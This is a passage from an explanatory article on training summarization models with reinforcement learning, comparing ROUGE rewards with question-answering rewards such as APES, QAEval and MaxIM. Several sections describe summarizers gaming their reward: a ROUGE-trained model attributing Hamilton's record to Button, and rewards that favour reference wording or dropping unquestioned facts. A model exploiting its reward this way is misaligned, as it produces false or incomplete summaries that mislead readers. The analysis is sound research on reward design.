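# Rewarding summaries by what a reader can answer or do with them

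## What is a summarizer rewarded for, and what does word overlap miss?

An automatic text summarizer is a computer program that produces a short text that keeps the main information of a longer one. Extractive summarizers copy sentences or phrases from the source. Abstractive summarizers write the summary word by word and may use wording that isn't in the source. Modern abstractive summarizers are language models, which assign a probability to each possible next word given the words so far. What a model learns to write depends on how its developers score its output during training.

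Training usually starts with imitation. Developers collect documents with human-written summaries, called reference summaries, and train the model to give each next word of the reference a higher probability. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, named two weaknesses of this method. During training the model always continues from a correct, human-written beginning, but in use it continues from its own words, so its mistakes accumulate. A document also has many acceptable summaries, and imitation gives credit for reproducing only one.

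Reinforcement learning does not require the model to reproduce the reference. The model writes a whole summary of its own, a scoring program gives it a single number, the reward, and training makes summaries with high rewards more probable. Researchers call the summarizer the policy, their general term for whatever chooses actions, and here each action is the choice of the next word. Any procedure that returns a number can supply the reward. The reward does not have to be a smooth function of the model's parameters, so it can be a count of matching words or an exam mark, neither of which is smooth.

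### How one number changes the model

Let $x$ be the source document, $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters, and $y^s$ a summary sampled from the model, which means that a random draw picks each word according to the model's own probabilities. The probability of the whole summary is $p_\theta(y^s \mid x)$ and its reward is $r(y^s)$. The aim is to raise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[r(y^s)]$, the average over all the summaries the model might write. The policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to move the parameters:

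$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y^s)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y^s) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^s \mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^s \mid x)$ is the change in parameters that would make this summary more probable. The bracket in front of it sets the size and sign of that change. In practice, the average is estimated from a single sampled summary.

The symbol $b$ is the baseline, a reference level for the reward. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is no baseline, training raises the probability of every sampled summary, only less so for bad ones, and with few samples the result is very noisy. Subtracting $b$ makes training lower the probability of summaries whose reward falls below it. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) explain in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* why this does not bias the training. As long as $b$ does not depend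 on the sampled text, its average contribution is $b$ times the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1.

Their own choice of baseline was the reward of the model's greedy output $\hat{y}$, the text that results from taking the most probable word at every step. They devised this self-critical method for image captions. Paulus and colleagues carried it over to summaries and wrote it as a loss, a quantity that training makes smaller:

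$$L_{rl} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_{t=1}^{n'} \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $y^s_t$ is the $t$-th word of the sampled summary and $n'$ is its number of words, so the sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sample. Suppose the greedy summary scores 0.40 and the sampled one 0.55. The bracket is then −0.15, and minimizing the loss makes the sampled summary more probable. If the sample scores 0.30 instead, the bracket is +0.10, and training makes the sample less probable. The method gets its baseline from one extra run of the model, so it needs no second network to estimate one.

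The same bracketed term multiplies the update for every word in the sampled summary. A sample with five correct statements and one false one may well score higher than the greedy version, and the update then makes the false statement more probable along with the correct ones. Rennie and colleagues also tried a separate baseline for each word position, but found no significant further gain on captions. The update depends only on comparing the rewards of two summaries of the same document, so any error in that comparison directly affects what the model learns.

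### Counting shared words

For years the standard reward was ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), a family of scores from 2004 that compare a candidate summary with a reference summary.

ROUGE-1 counts single words that the two texts share. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the candidate; recall is the same number divided by the words in the reference. Their usual combination is

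$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of each text. Researchers often multiply the results by 100.

A one-sentence reference might be "Inspectors found cracks, so the Varna bridge closed on Monday." The candidate "The Varna bridge closed, so inspectors found cracks on Monday" makes the closure lead to the discovery, which reverses the cause. But it uses the same ten words, so precision, recall and F1 on ROUGE-1 are all 1.0. Six of its nine adjacent word pairs also occur in the reference ("the Varna", "Varna bridge", "bridge closed", "inspectors found", "found cracks", "on Monday"), which gives 6/9 on ROUGE-2. The longest sequence of words that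 appears in the same order in both, allowing gaps, is "the Varna bridge closed on Monday", six words out of ten.

A correct paraphrase scores much lower. "Because safety checks revealed fractures, the Varna crossing shut Monday" also has ten words, but shares only "the", "Varna" and "Monday" with the reference. A third candidate, "The Varna bridge closed on Monday", is true but leaves out the reason. Its precision is perfect and its recall is 6/10.

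| Candidate (F1 scores) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, cause reversed | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True, but reason missing | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| True paraphrase, complete | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L penalize the reversal enough to score it below the incomplete sentence, but all three metrics score it far above the paraphrase, which is the only candidate that is both true and complete. If a summarizer samples the paraphrase and its greedy output is the reversed sentence, training on any of these rewards would teach it to avoid the paraphrase.

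Something close to this happened in a real training run by Paulus and colleagues. One article in their test set reports that the racing driver Jenson Button failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix, and its reference summary adds that Lewis Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg all season. The model trained on ROUGE alone wrote "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain", followed by stray words and full stops. Nearly all the words in that claim appear in the reference, but the claim there is about Hamilton. The summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the one from the model trained by imitation scored 41.6.

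### Why ROUGE became the default reward, and where it fails

ROUGE was a reasonable choice of reward. It is automatic, takes little compute, and needs only the reference summaries that training sets already contain. Most of this work used a collection of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, which gave Paulus and colleagues 287,113 training examples. The field also ranked its systems by ROUGE, and reinforcement learning let developers train directly on that score. On the CNN/Daily Mail test set, their imitation-trained model reached 38.3 on ROUGE-1, slightly below the 39.2 from copying the first three sentences of each article. Training on ROUGE-L raised the model's ROUGE-1 score to 41.2.

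The same authors knew that a model can raise such a score without writing anything more readable or relevant, and human raters found the ROUGE-only model's summaries the hardest to read. When they tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off in mid-sentence. To fix this, they added the imitation loss back in: $L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1-\gamma) L_{ml}$, where $L_{ml}$ is the imitation loss and $\gamma$ is a weight, set at 0.9984 because the two losses differ in size. The imitation loss keeps the sentences fluent, but the reward still doesn't measure whether a summary correctly states who did what.

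ROUGE's reputation rested on comparisons between whole systems, where its scores, averaged over many documents, rank systems much as people do. It agrees less well with people when ranking several summaries of one document. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, tested this on 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles, each with four machine-written summaries and one written by a person. Five crowd workers rated the overall quality of each summary. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the ratings (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2 and 0.27 for ROUGE-L. The researchers called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked in the top two of its five. Of the summaries that ROUGE-L picked out as good, 39% met that standard.

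Reinforcement learning operates at this level, since the self-critical bracket compares two summaries of one document. Random errors might partly cancel over hundreds of thousands of updates, but a consistent preference for the reference's wording would not.

Part of the problem is that large collections supply only one reference per document, so the Varna paraphrase's score depends on whether one writer chose "bridge" or "crossing". Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019), in *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*, cite earlier findings that ROUGE matches human scores for individual summaries much less closely when only one reference is available. On a smaller collection with several references, they measured a correlation of 0.59 between ROUGE-1 and a manual content score. Böhm and colleagues' comparable figure is 0.30, but the texts and human scores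 differ, so the gap is only suggestive. Böhm and colleagues also tried scores that compare numerical representations of meaning instead of words, still against the single reference. The correlations barely improved, which also suggests that word matching is only part of the problem.

More references would help the paraphrase. They would do nothing about the reversed sentence, which would still match the first reference perfectly.

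### Judging a summary by what people can do with it

Summarization researchers had long used both intrinsic and extrinsic evaluations. An intrinsic evaluation judges the text of the summary, for instance by its fluency or its similarity to an ideal summary. An extrinsic evaluation judges how well the summary helps someone complete a task. Jing, Barzilay and colleagues (1998), in *Summarization evaluation methods*, ran a large experiment of each kind, with information retrieval as the task. Summary length affected the two evaluations differently. Accuracy measured against an ideal summary fell as summaries grew longer, while in the retrieval task length and accuracy seemed to vary at random. An extrinsic score, like an intrinsic one, therefore depends on how the experimenter sets up the test as well as on the summary.

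*The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) describes SUMMAC, the first large independent evaluation of this kind, which the US government completed in May 1998. It tested sixteen systems, most of them extractive, with 51 professional information analysts as readers. In the main task, an analyst saw a topic and a text, without knowing whether the text was a full newspaper article or a summary, and decided whether the document was relevant to the topic. The correct answers came from earlier judgements of the full articles.

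With full articles, the analysts took 59 seconds per decision and reached an F-score of 0.67 (combining precision and recall as above, but for decisions). With summaries of unrestricted length, some as short as 17% of the article, they took 33 seconds and reached 0.64, a difference that was not statistically significant. Summaries limited to 10% of the article cut the time to 20 seconds, but the F-score fell to 0.53. It fell mainly because analysts rejected relevant documents, which indicates that the summaries had left out the relevant information. A low ROUGE score does not distinguish missing content from different wording.

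A second task was less informative. Analysts assigned each document to one of five categories or to none, and their F-score was only 0.50 even with the full article. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the fourteen systems that took part. If readers do badly with the full source, their results are a poor measure of the summarizer, and a training reward based on them would hardly differ between good and bad summaries.

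Mani and colleagues also report a question-answering test. Evaluators wrote questions that any document relevant to a topic should answer. For the topic of prison overcrowding, one question asked for the name of each overcrowded facility. The systems received the document and the topic but not the questions, and the evaluators then searched each summary for the answers. SUMMAC classed this test as intrinsic, since the evaluators checked the summaries against a key and nobody had to use them to do a task. The scores from a program that measured the overlap between summaries and answer passages correlated with the human scores at above 0.97. High agreement is to be expected here because the systems mostly copied sentences, and a copied answer shares its words with the key. An abstractive summary can give the same answer in different words, which an overlap measure may miss.

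Extrinsic tests took too much human time to be used in training. The SUMMAC analysts worked for 16 to 20 hours each, or 800 to 1,000 hours in total, for one evaluation. McKeown, Passonneau and colleagues later needed four groups of people in *Do Summaries Help?* to test whether summaries of several news articles help with directed research. Self-critical training on the CNN/Daily Mail articles has to score two summaries for each of 287,113 documents. At 33 seconds per summary, one pass through the data would take human readers about 5,300 hours.

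The following sections examine a proposal to put a model in the reader's place. Eyal and colleagues automated the question-answering test in this way, then built a summarizer to raise the resulting score. According to Böhm and colleagues, Arumae and Liu used success on fill-in-the-blank questions as a reward in reinforcement learning. In the formulas above, only $r$ changes. It becomes the success of a reader, usually a model with fixed parameters, that sees the summary but not the source and must answer questions or carry out some other task.

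The change could reverse the ranking in the Varna bridge example. A competent reader can tell from the paraphrase why the bridge closed, but the sentence with the reversed cause gives no reason for the closure. Both let the reader answer which bridge closed, so the ranking depends heavily on the choice of questions.

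## How does a question-answering reward score a summary?

A question-answering reward turns a summary into a number in five steps. A program chooses pieces of text to serve as answers, usually from the reference summary, and forms a question for each. The reader answers the questions from the candidate summary alone. A marking rule compares each answer with the expected one, and the average mark is the reward:

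$$r(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(M(q_i, y),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $y$ is the summary, $q_i$ is one of the $n$ questions, $a_i$ is its expected answer, $M(q_i, y)$ is the reader's answer, and $s$ is the marking rule. The result is the $r$ in the self-critical loss.

### APES: restoring the missing names

Eyal and colleagues' metric, APES (Answering Performance for Evaluation of Summaries), is a simple, complete version of this pipeline. Software finds every named person, nationality, organization, place or facility in the reference summary and blanks out each one in turn to make a cloze question whose answer is the missing name. One reference in their data reports that Arsenal beat Burnley, Aaron Ramsey scored the goal and the win cut Chelsea's lead in the league. Its three sentences yield six questions, such as "a goal from ____ secured all three points". If the reader can restore four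 of the six names from a candidate summary, the candidate scores 0.67.

The CNN/Daily Mail articles already had questions. The collection began as a reading test, and its makers created 1,384,887 questions on 312,085 articles by deleting names from the human-written highlights. Other researchers later put the names back and used the highlights as reference summaries. Eyal and colleagues could also use an existing reader, a network that an earlier team had trained on the CNN questions.

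That reader makes mistakes. It restored only 85.5% of the names when it read the reference summaries, which contain every answer. It restored 61.1% when it read the full articles, because an article contains many more names to confuse it. Eyal and colleagues treat this figure as the realistic upper limit for a summarizer. The first three sentences of each article scored 45.1%. Randomly shuffling the words of the reference summaries lowered their score to 30.9% but left their ROUGE-1 at 100, so the metric responds to word order, though the reader could still restore almost a third of the names.

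APES initially measured summary quality about as well as ROUGE. On a small collection, it correlated at 0.61 with Pyramid, a manual content score, compared with 0.60 for ROUGE-L and 0.59 for ROUGE-1. To produce Pyramid scores, human annotators mark the facts that a summary shares with several references. APES correlated with the ROUGE variants at only 0.61 to 0.67, whereas most of those variants correlate with each other at around 0.9, so APES seems to measure something that they miss.

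However, a score based on names can't distinguish between the three candidates from the earlier Varna bridge comparison, because the only name in the reference is the bridge's, and all three contain it.

### Three questions about the Varna bridge

Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, widened the choice of answers to noun phrases of any kind, such as "cracks" or "several churches". In their metric, QAEval, a separate language model writes the questions. They fine-tuned it on 55,000 human-written question-answer pairs. It receives a sentence with the answer phrase marked and writes a question to fit. Its questions were clumsy and tended to copy most of the sentence, including dates. Even so, the scores agreed with human ratings of individual summaries about as well as when an expert wrote the questions,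 and they ranked whole systems slightly better. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the extra words give the reader more to match against the summary.

The Varna reference was "Inspectors found cracks, so the Varna bridge closed on Monday." Suppose we generate three questions from it: when the bridge closed, what inspectors found, and why it closed. The answers in this table are invented for illustration.

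| Question (expected answer) | Cause reversed | Reason missing | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did it close? (Monday) | Monday | Monday | Monday |
| What did inspectors find? (cracks) | cracks | no answer | fractures |
| Why did it close? (inspectors found cracks) | no answer | no answer | safety checks revealed fractures |
| Reward, exact wording required | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Reward, same meaning accepted | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

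Only the "why" question exposes the reversed cause in "The Varna bridge closed, so inspectors found cracks on Monday." The summary gets full marks on the other two questions. The reader gets the day of the closure right because Monday is the only day mentioned, although the sentence strictly gives it as the day the cracks were found. The choice of which facts get a question therefore matters a lot, and the next section discusses it.

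The last two rows show a different problem. If the marking rule requires the exact wording, the reversed sentence still scores higher than the true paraphrase, as it did under ROUGE. Asking the right question helps only if the rule also counts correct answers that are worded differently.

### Marking the answers

Exact match, the strictest rule, gives 1 if the two strings agree, usually after lowercasing both, and 0 otherwise. "Start of the week" scores 0 if the expected answer is "Monday". The signal is also sparse. With three questions, the reward can take only four values, and when the sampled and greedy summaries get the same number right, the self-critical bracket is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Right-or-wrong rewards are still in use. *EffComp* (2026) trains a model to select the sentences that a language model will use to answer one question. A correct answer receives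 a fixed reward plus a bonus for a short selection, while a wrong answer receives a penalty that grows as the selection gets shorter.

Token F1 applies the ROUGE-1 formula to the words of the answer, so it gives partial credit for matching words. "On Monday" for "Monday" gets 0.67 instead of 0, but "Start of the week" still gets 0, and "31 March 2001" gets 0.67 when the right date is 31 March 2000. *ListQA* (2026), a test of how well models recall lists of facts, warns of the same error with years. *Using Question Answering Rewards to Improve Abstractive Summarization* (Gunasekara, Feigenblat and colleagues, 2021) compares letters instead of words, counting the single-letter edits between the two answers. "Sunday" becomes "Monday" with two edits, so the wrong day would earn most of the credit.

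A reward can also use the probability the reader gives to the expected answer, whatever the reader actually answers. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite!*, computed both this probability, which they call confidence, and token F1. Confidence registers small improvements. If a clearer summary raises the reader's probability for "Monday" from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward goes up even if the reader still answers something else. With questions from the reference summaries, confidence correlated only weakly with human ratings of relevance (0.23), as did token F1 (0.19) and ROUGE-L (0.18).

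If the reader samples its answer according to its own probabilities, its average exact-match score equals the probability of the expected answer. Using that probability as the reward gives the same signal on average, without the noise from sampling. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) describe this relation in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* for models that learn to reason before they answer. It holds only if a single string counts as correct, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states explicitly. If "Monday" and "on Monday" are both acceptable, the probability of one of them understates how often the reader is right.

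Long answers cause more trouble. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model handles one at a time. Ten tokens at 0.5 each give 0.001. A better summary that lifts every token to 0.6 brings the product to 0.006, so the reward hardly moves. The average log-likelihood avoids this by adding logarithms and dividing by the length of the answer:

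$$\ell(a \mid q, y) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p_M(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, q, y)$$

In the same example, the log-probability rises from −0.69 to −0.51. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared exact-match, probability and log-probability rewards on mathematics problems and on questions with long written answers. With long answers, training on exact match or plain probability brought no improvement, while log-probability rewards did about as well as imitation. Only log-probability rewards worked in every setting, though none of the tests involved summaries.

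The logarithm makes the reward sensitive to single words. Suppose an answer has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. If one drops to 0.01 because the reader would have used a synonym there, the average log-likelihood falls from −0.11 to −1.01, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.37. The plain average of the five probabilities falls only to 0.72. *RLPR* (2025), another method for training reasoning, uses the plain average for this reason. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found such averages less reliable overall, so the choice probably depends on how long the answers are and how much their wording can vary.

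Likelihoods also depend on how hard the question is. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads a scientific paper in pieces and keeps a running summary, which another model scores by the average log-likelihood of the answers to five questions. On papers held out for testing, the raw score barely correlated (0.05) with how well a reader did with the summary, because answers to easy questions score well whatever the summary contains. Subtracting the score that the same questions get with no summary raised the correlation to 0.32. In self-critical training this subtraction would cancel out, since both summaries are scored on the same questions. It matters in *MaxIM* because the method then puts the score through an S-shaped curve, so the reward for a given improvement depends on the starting score.

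Finally, a second language model can act as judge. It is given the question, the expected answer and the reader's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the standard argument for using a judge, which is that a string comparison rejects "the FBI" when the expected answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A judge could also accept "fractures" for "cracks". "Start of the week" is harder to judge because some calendars begin on Sunday, so two careful people might disagree about it.

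A judge can give partial credit. The scheme in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) allows 0, 2 or 4 points and averages the scores from two prompts that present the answers in different orders, to offset any preference for position. In *SUMONE* (2026), the reader reconstructs whole missing blocks of text from the summary, and a judge scores how much of each block the reader recovered and how much of the reconstruction was correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models mark free-form answers much more accurately when given a reference answer.

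Judging adds a model call for every answer. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) makes fewer calls on its search questions by running exact match first and using the judge only when the strings differ. This still credits correct paraphrases, but the judge never checks an answer that matched by luck.

### Where the pipeline goes wrong

Deutsch and colleagues measured how much error the reader and the marking rule introduce. Their reader was a language model they had fine-tuned on questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that can't be answered from the passage. It either copies a span of text from the summary or returns nothing, which scores 0. One of the researchers answered about 2,900 of the generated questions by hand for summaries from the 2008 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), and 2,300 more for CNN/Daily Mail.

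The reader was bad at telling whether a summary contained an answer. Its F1 score on this decision was 92.0 on its usual Wikipedia material, 75.3 on CNN/Daily Mail and 52.4 on TAC, where only 14% of the questions had an answer in the summary. In the Varna example, a reader with this weakness might answer the "why" question with "inspectors found cracks" because those words appear in the reversed sentence, and the false summary would then get full marks.

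When the reader and the annotator agreed that an answer existed, most of the remaining errors came from the marking. On TAC, the human accepted 84.3% of the reader's answers, while exact match accepted 30.5% and token F1 averaged 47.2. The CNN/Daily Mail figures were similar (86.3, 33.2 and 52.0). In one case the expected answer was "The February assassination" and the reader returned "The killing of Lebanon's former PM Rafiq Hariri". These describe the same event, but the reader's answer scores about zero under both exact match and token F1. Such marking errors fall on summaries that word things differently from the reference, so training on this reward would push a summarizer back towards the reference's phrasing, much as ROUGE does.

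The researchers replaced the machine's work with the human's to see what better components could achieve. The figures below are correlations with human ratings of individual TAC summaries.

| Who answers | Who marks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Token F1 | 0.31 |
| Human | Token F1 | 0.43 |
| Model | Human | 0.44 |
| Human | Human | 0.58 |

The Pyramid score reached 0.63 on the same summaries, and the best of the other automatic metrics reached 0.42. This is only weak evidence that the method has room to improve, because the sample was just four systems on ten inputs, none of the differences was statistically significant, and the same exercise on CNN/Daily Mail showed no pattern.

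On TAC 2008, Deutsch and colleagues found that QAEval with token F1 correlated at 0.90 with human ratings when it ranked whole systems, but at 0.46 when it ranked summaries of the same input. They attribute the gap to the number of questions. A system is scored on more than 5,000, enough for much of the noise to average out, while a single summary is scored on about 110. This is a problem for training, which has to use the scores of individual summaries, usually from far fewer questions. Gunasekara and colleagues had an average of 2.5 question-answer pairs per summary on one dataset and 1.4 on the other.

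### Language-model readers and the cost of a training step

Until about 2021, each step in the pipeline needed its own specially trained model. Gunasekara and colleagues used one network to write questions and another to pick answer spans. A model that picks spans can only copy text, so it has no single span to return if the summary spreads a reason over two sentences.

By 2025 researchers could prompt general language models both to write the questions and to answer them. In *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (2025), models write a quiz and debate its faults, and an "examinee" model answers from the summary with a letter, true or false, or a short phrase. In Jeong and colleagues' scientific-reading experiment, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash read each full paper and wrote five multiple-choice questions that required more than one section to answer. A frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered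 them from the final summary, and could reply that the summary held too little information. Multiple choice avoids the paraphrase problem because the answer is one letter, which exact match can't misjudge. But it also makes guessing easier, and a general language model may already know the answer, so these readers need checks, which a later section describes.

The amount of computation depends on how many summaries each training step samples, how many questions the reader answers about each one, and whether it has to write its answers. Questions drawn from a reference summary or a source can be stored and reused. Gunasekara and colleagues also drew questions from every new candidate summary to catch invented content, so their question writer had to run throughout training. They kept the computation manageable by using one question per sentence. Scialom and colleagues cut back their experiments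 because of the computation required.

Model readers are much faster than people. APES scored 11,490 summaries in about 40 minutes in a single process, which is 0.2 seconds per summary. A pass through the CNN/Daily Mail training articles would take human readers 5,300 hours. At APES's speed, it would take about 33 hours.

Today's readers are far larger, but probability-based marking greatly reduces the computation they need, because a language model writes an answer one token at a time but can score a given answer in a single pass. At each training step, Jeong and colleagues sampled 64 runs through papers of up to 20 pieces, producing as many as 1,280 summaries. Each summary got two scoring passes, one for the answers to all five questions and one to check that its text followed from what the model had read. They stopped this scoring after 600 of the 1,000 steps. Training took about 1.25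 times the computation of a run rewarded only for the answers given after the last piece.

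## Which content do the questions protect?

Under a question-answering reward, two summaries that lead the reader to the same answers with the same confidence earn the same reward, whatever else they contain. Arumae and Liu (2018) recognized in *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* that, as a result, their trained summarizer would leave out the content of any reference-summary sentence that no question came from.

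### A bound on the information conveyed

Information theory makes the point exact. Let $Z$ be the summary (the earlier formulas called it $y$) and $Y$ the correct answers to the questions. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain the answers are before anyone reads the summary. The mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ is the amount by which the summary reduces that uncertainty. The reader $q$ gives the correct answers the probability $q(Y \mid Z)$. Jeong and colleagues base the reward in *MaxIM* on an inequality that they credit to a 2003 paper by Barber and Agakov:

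$$I(Y;Z) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(Y \mid Z)]$$

The last term is the average log-likelihood of the correct answers, which is zero if the reader is always certain and right, and negative otherwise. The summary conveys at least the initial uncertainty, $H(Y)$, minus the uncertainty the reader still shows about the correct answers. The summarizer can't change $H(Y)$ when the questions and documents are fixed, so a higher log-likelihood reward raises the minimum information the summary is guaranteed to convey about the answers.

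Suppose the only question is which of four equally likely days a bridge closed on. The entropy is then 2 bits. If the reader always gives the correct day a probability of one half, the last term is −1 bit, so the summary must convey at least 1 bit. If the summary states the day plainly, it conveys 2 bits, and the 1-bit difference comes from the reader's error. In general, the gap between the two sides of the inequality equals the reader's error, measured as the average divergence between its probabilities and those of an ideal reader. A summarizer can therefore raise its reward by adding information about the answers or by choosing wording that this reader handles well.

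The formula counts only the content of a summary that bears on the answers, $Y$. Jeong and colleagues consider a summary with one part that bears on the answers and another that is unrelated to them. The unrelated part doesn't change how much information the summary carries about $Y$, even if the model invented that part.

### What a length limit removes

Suppose a news report has five facts about the Varna bridge: the day it closed, the reason, the mayor's name, the diversion route, and a warning that the footpath underneath is unsafe. Each fact takes eight words to state. Three questions ask for the day, the reason and the mayor's name. The reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 if the summary states the fact and 0.1 if it doesn't, and the reward is the average of the three probabilities.

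| Facts in the summary | Words | Reward | Reward minus 0.005 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, reason, mayor's name | 24 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Day, reason, footpath warning | 24 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| All five | 40 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

With a limit of 24 words, training favours the mayor's name over the warning. With no limit, keeping or dropping the two facts that no question covers doesn't change the reward. The last column replaces the limit with a penalty on length, as *SUMONE* does in its reward. The summarizer then earns a higher reward by dropping both facts, even when it has room for them.

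A summarizer doesn't normally see the questions, so it can't tell which facts in a given document they cover. It learns from many documents which kinds of fact are usually rewarded. If the question writer often asks about names and rarely about warnings, the summarizer will favor names over warnings, even in documents where the warning matters most.

Summaries also run short of space because the summarizer doesn't know the questions, so it needs room for every fact that might come up. Jeong and colleagues calculate the most information that a summary of $K$ tokens can carry, and this limit is high. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single token could identify any of the 1,024 possible answer sheets for five four-option questions, but only if the summarizer knew the questions. In their test on scientific papers, which deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer, *MaxIM* scored 34%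 with a budget of 100 tokens, 66% with 500 and 67% with 800.

A summarizer that reads a document in pieces can also use up its space too early. If it is trained only on immediate reward, it can fill that space with true but useless details from the first piece and leave no room for later pieces. When Jeong and colleagues trained one model on the updates with the best immediate scores, it did no better than the same model without training (29% against 31%).

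### Names, noun phrases and what escapes them

The choice of answers determines which facts get a question. Deutsch and colleagues measured how much content three ways of choosing answers cover. One author wrote 801 questions by hand for 20 reference summaries from TAC 2008, then matched each question to the content units that human annotators had marked for the Pyramid score.

| Answers | Questions per summary | Content units reached | Questions that match a unit |
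|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 11.7 | 57% | 83% |
| Maximal noun phrases | 17.3 | 77% | 82% |
| Noun chunks | 28.8 | 91% | 79% |

A maximal noun phrase includes everything attached to the noun, while a noun chunk is a short phrase that leaves out the attachments after the noun. In "Several churches in Baghdad have been attacked", the maximal phrase is "several churches in Baghdad", the chunks are "several churches" and "Baghdad", and the only named entity is "Baghdad". The annotators marked one content unit in this sentence, that several churches were attacked. A metric restricted to names misses this main fact because a question about the place doesn't test for it. The annotators' unit leaves out the place, and about a fifth of the noun-chunk questions ask for details of this kind that the content units lack.

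Noun chunks reach more units than names do, mainly because they produce about two and a half times as many questions. The figures describe the best case, because a person wrote the questions and the test didn't involve a reader that might answer them badly.

Some content gets no question of its own even when the questions are built from noun chunks. "A Turkish novelist was arrested" produces the question "Who was arrested?", and the nationality is only part of the answer. A summary that says "a novelist" still gets a token F1 of 0.80 over all the words, and one that says "a French novelist" gets 0.67.

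The questions protect verbs poorly for a different reason: verbs appear in the question and never as its answer. If the summary says the novelist was released instead of arrested, the reader should return no answer to "Who was arrested?" But Deutsch and colleagues' reader was poor at deciding whether a question could be answered, so it might well return "a Turkish novelist", which would earn full marks. The same goes for words such as "not" and "may".

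Rewarding summaries only for the names they contain is particularly uneven, because some kinds of text contain few names. Eyal and colleagues counted about 6 named entities per summary in CNN/Daily Mail but 0.87 in the TAC 2011 evaluation set. Within that set, summaries about accidents, attacks, health and endangered resources averaged 0.65, so at least 35% of them had no names and would yield no questions. Summaries about investigations and trials averaged 3.35. The correlation given earlier between APES and the Pyramid score comes only from the investigations and trials topic, which the researchers chose because it resembled their news data.

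On TAC 2008 as a whole, Deutsch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between APES and human ratings of individual summaries, compared with 0.46 for their noun-chunk questions. On CNN/Daily Mail, even with plenty of names to ask about, the correlations were lower, at 0.10 and 0.30. The two metrics also use different readers, so the choice of answers probably explains only part of the difference.

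### Does it help to ask more questions?

If more questions cover more content, training with more of them should produce fuller summaries. Arumae and Liu tested this on CNN articles with an extractive summarizer. They made one question from each sentence of the reference summary by blanking out either a name or the sentence's root word, usually its main verb. In "The first vials of an Ebola vaccine should land in Liberia Friday", they could blank out "Ebola", "Liberia" or "land". Every sentence has a root word, so every sentence could supply a question.

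Arumae and Liu then varied the number of questions per article from one to five. The number of distinct answers in the training set roughly doubled, from 23,700 to 50,300 for names and from 7,300 to 13,700 for root words. ROUGE-2 on the validation articles stayed between 10.8 and 11.2 in both versions, and one question did as well as any larger number. They suspect that their texts were too short for more questions to matter. The model read only the first 100 words of each article and selected about 40 of them.

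Other features of the experiment made an effect hard to see. The references averaged 3.5 sentences, and when an article ran out of sentences, the researchers repeated questions from the top ones, so the fifth question added no new answers. The reader was weak, restoring at most 16% of the names and 23% of the root words on validation articles. The reward also included a heavily weighted term for word pairs shared with the reference, which partly protected content that no question covered. The result is therefore poor evidence about long documents or better readers.

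### Questions from the reference or from the source

Questions taken from a reference summary reflect its writer's view of what is important. Eyal and colleagues deliberately treat every name in the reference as important. This separates good summaries from ones that merely contain many names. An existing summarizer they examined wrote 4.9 names per summary, not far below the 6.0 in the references, but only about 2.6 of them counted as important. But every training document needs a reference, and the summarizer gets no credit for a significant fact that the reference's writer left out.

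Questions taken from the source avoid both problems but bring in trivia. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, generate a question for every name and noun in the source. An earlier metric from the same group had given all such questions equal weight. The new one multiplies each question's score by a weight $w_i$ for its importance:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(1-u_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

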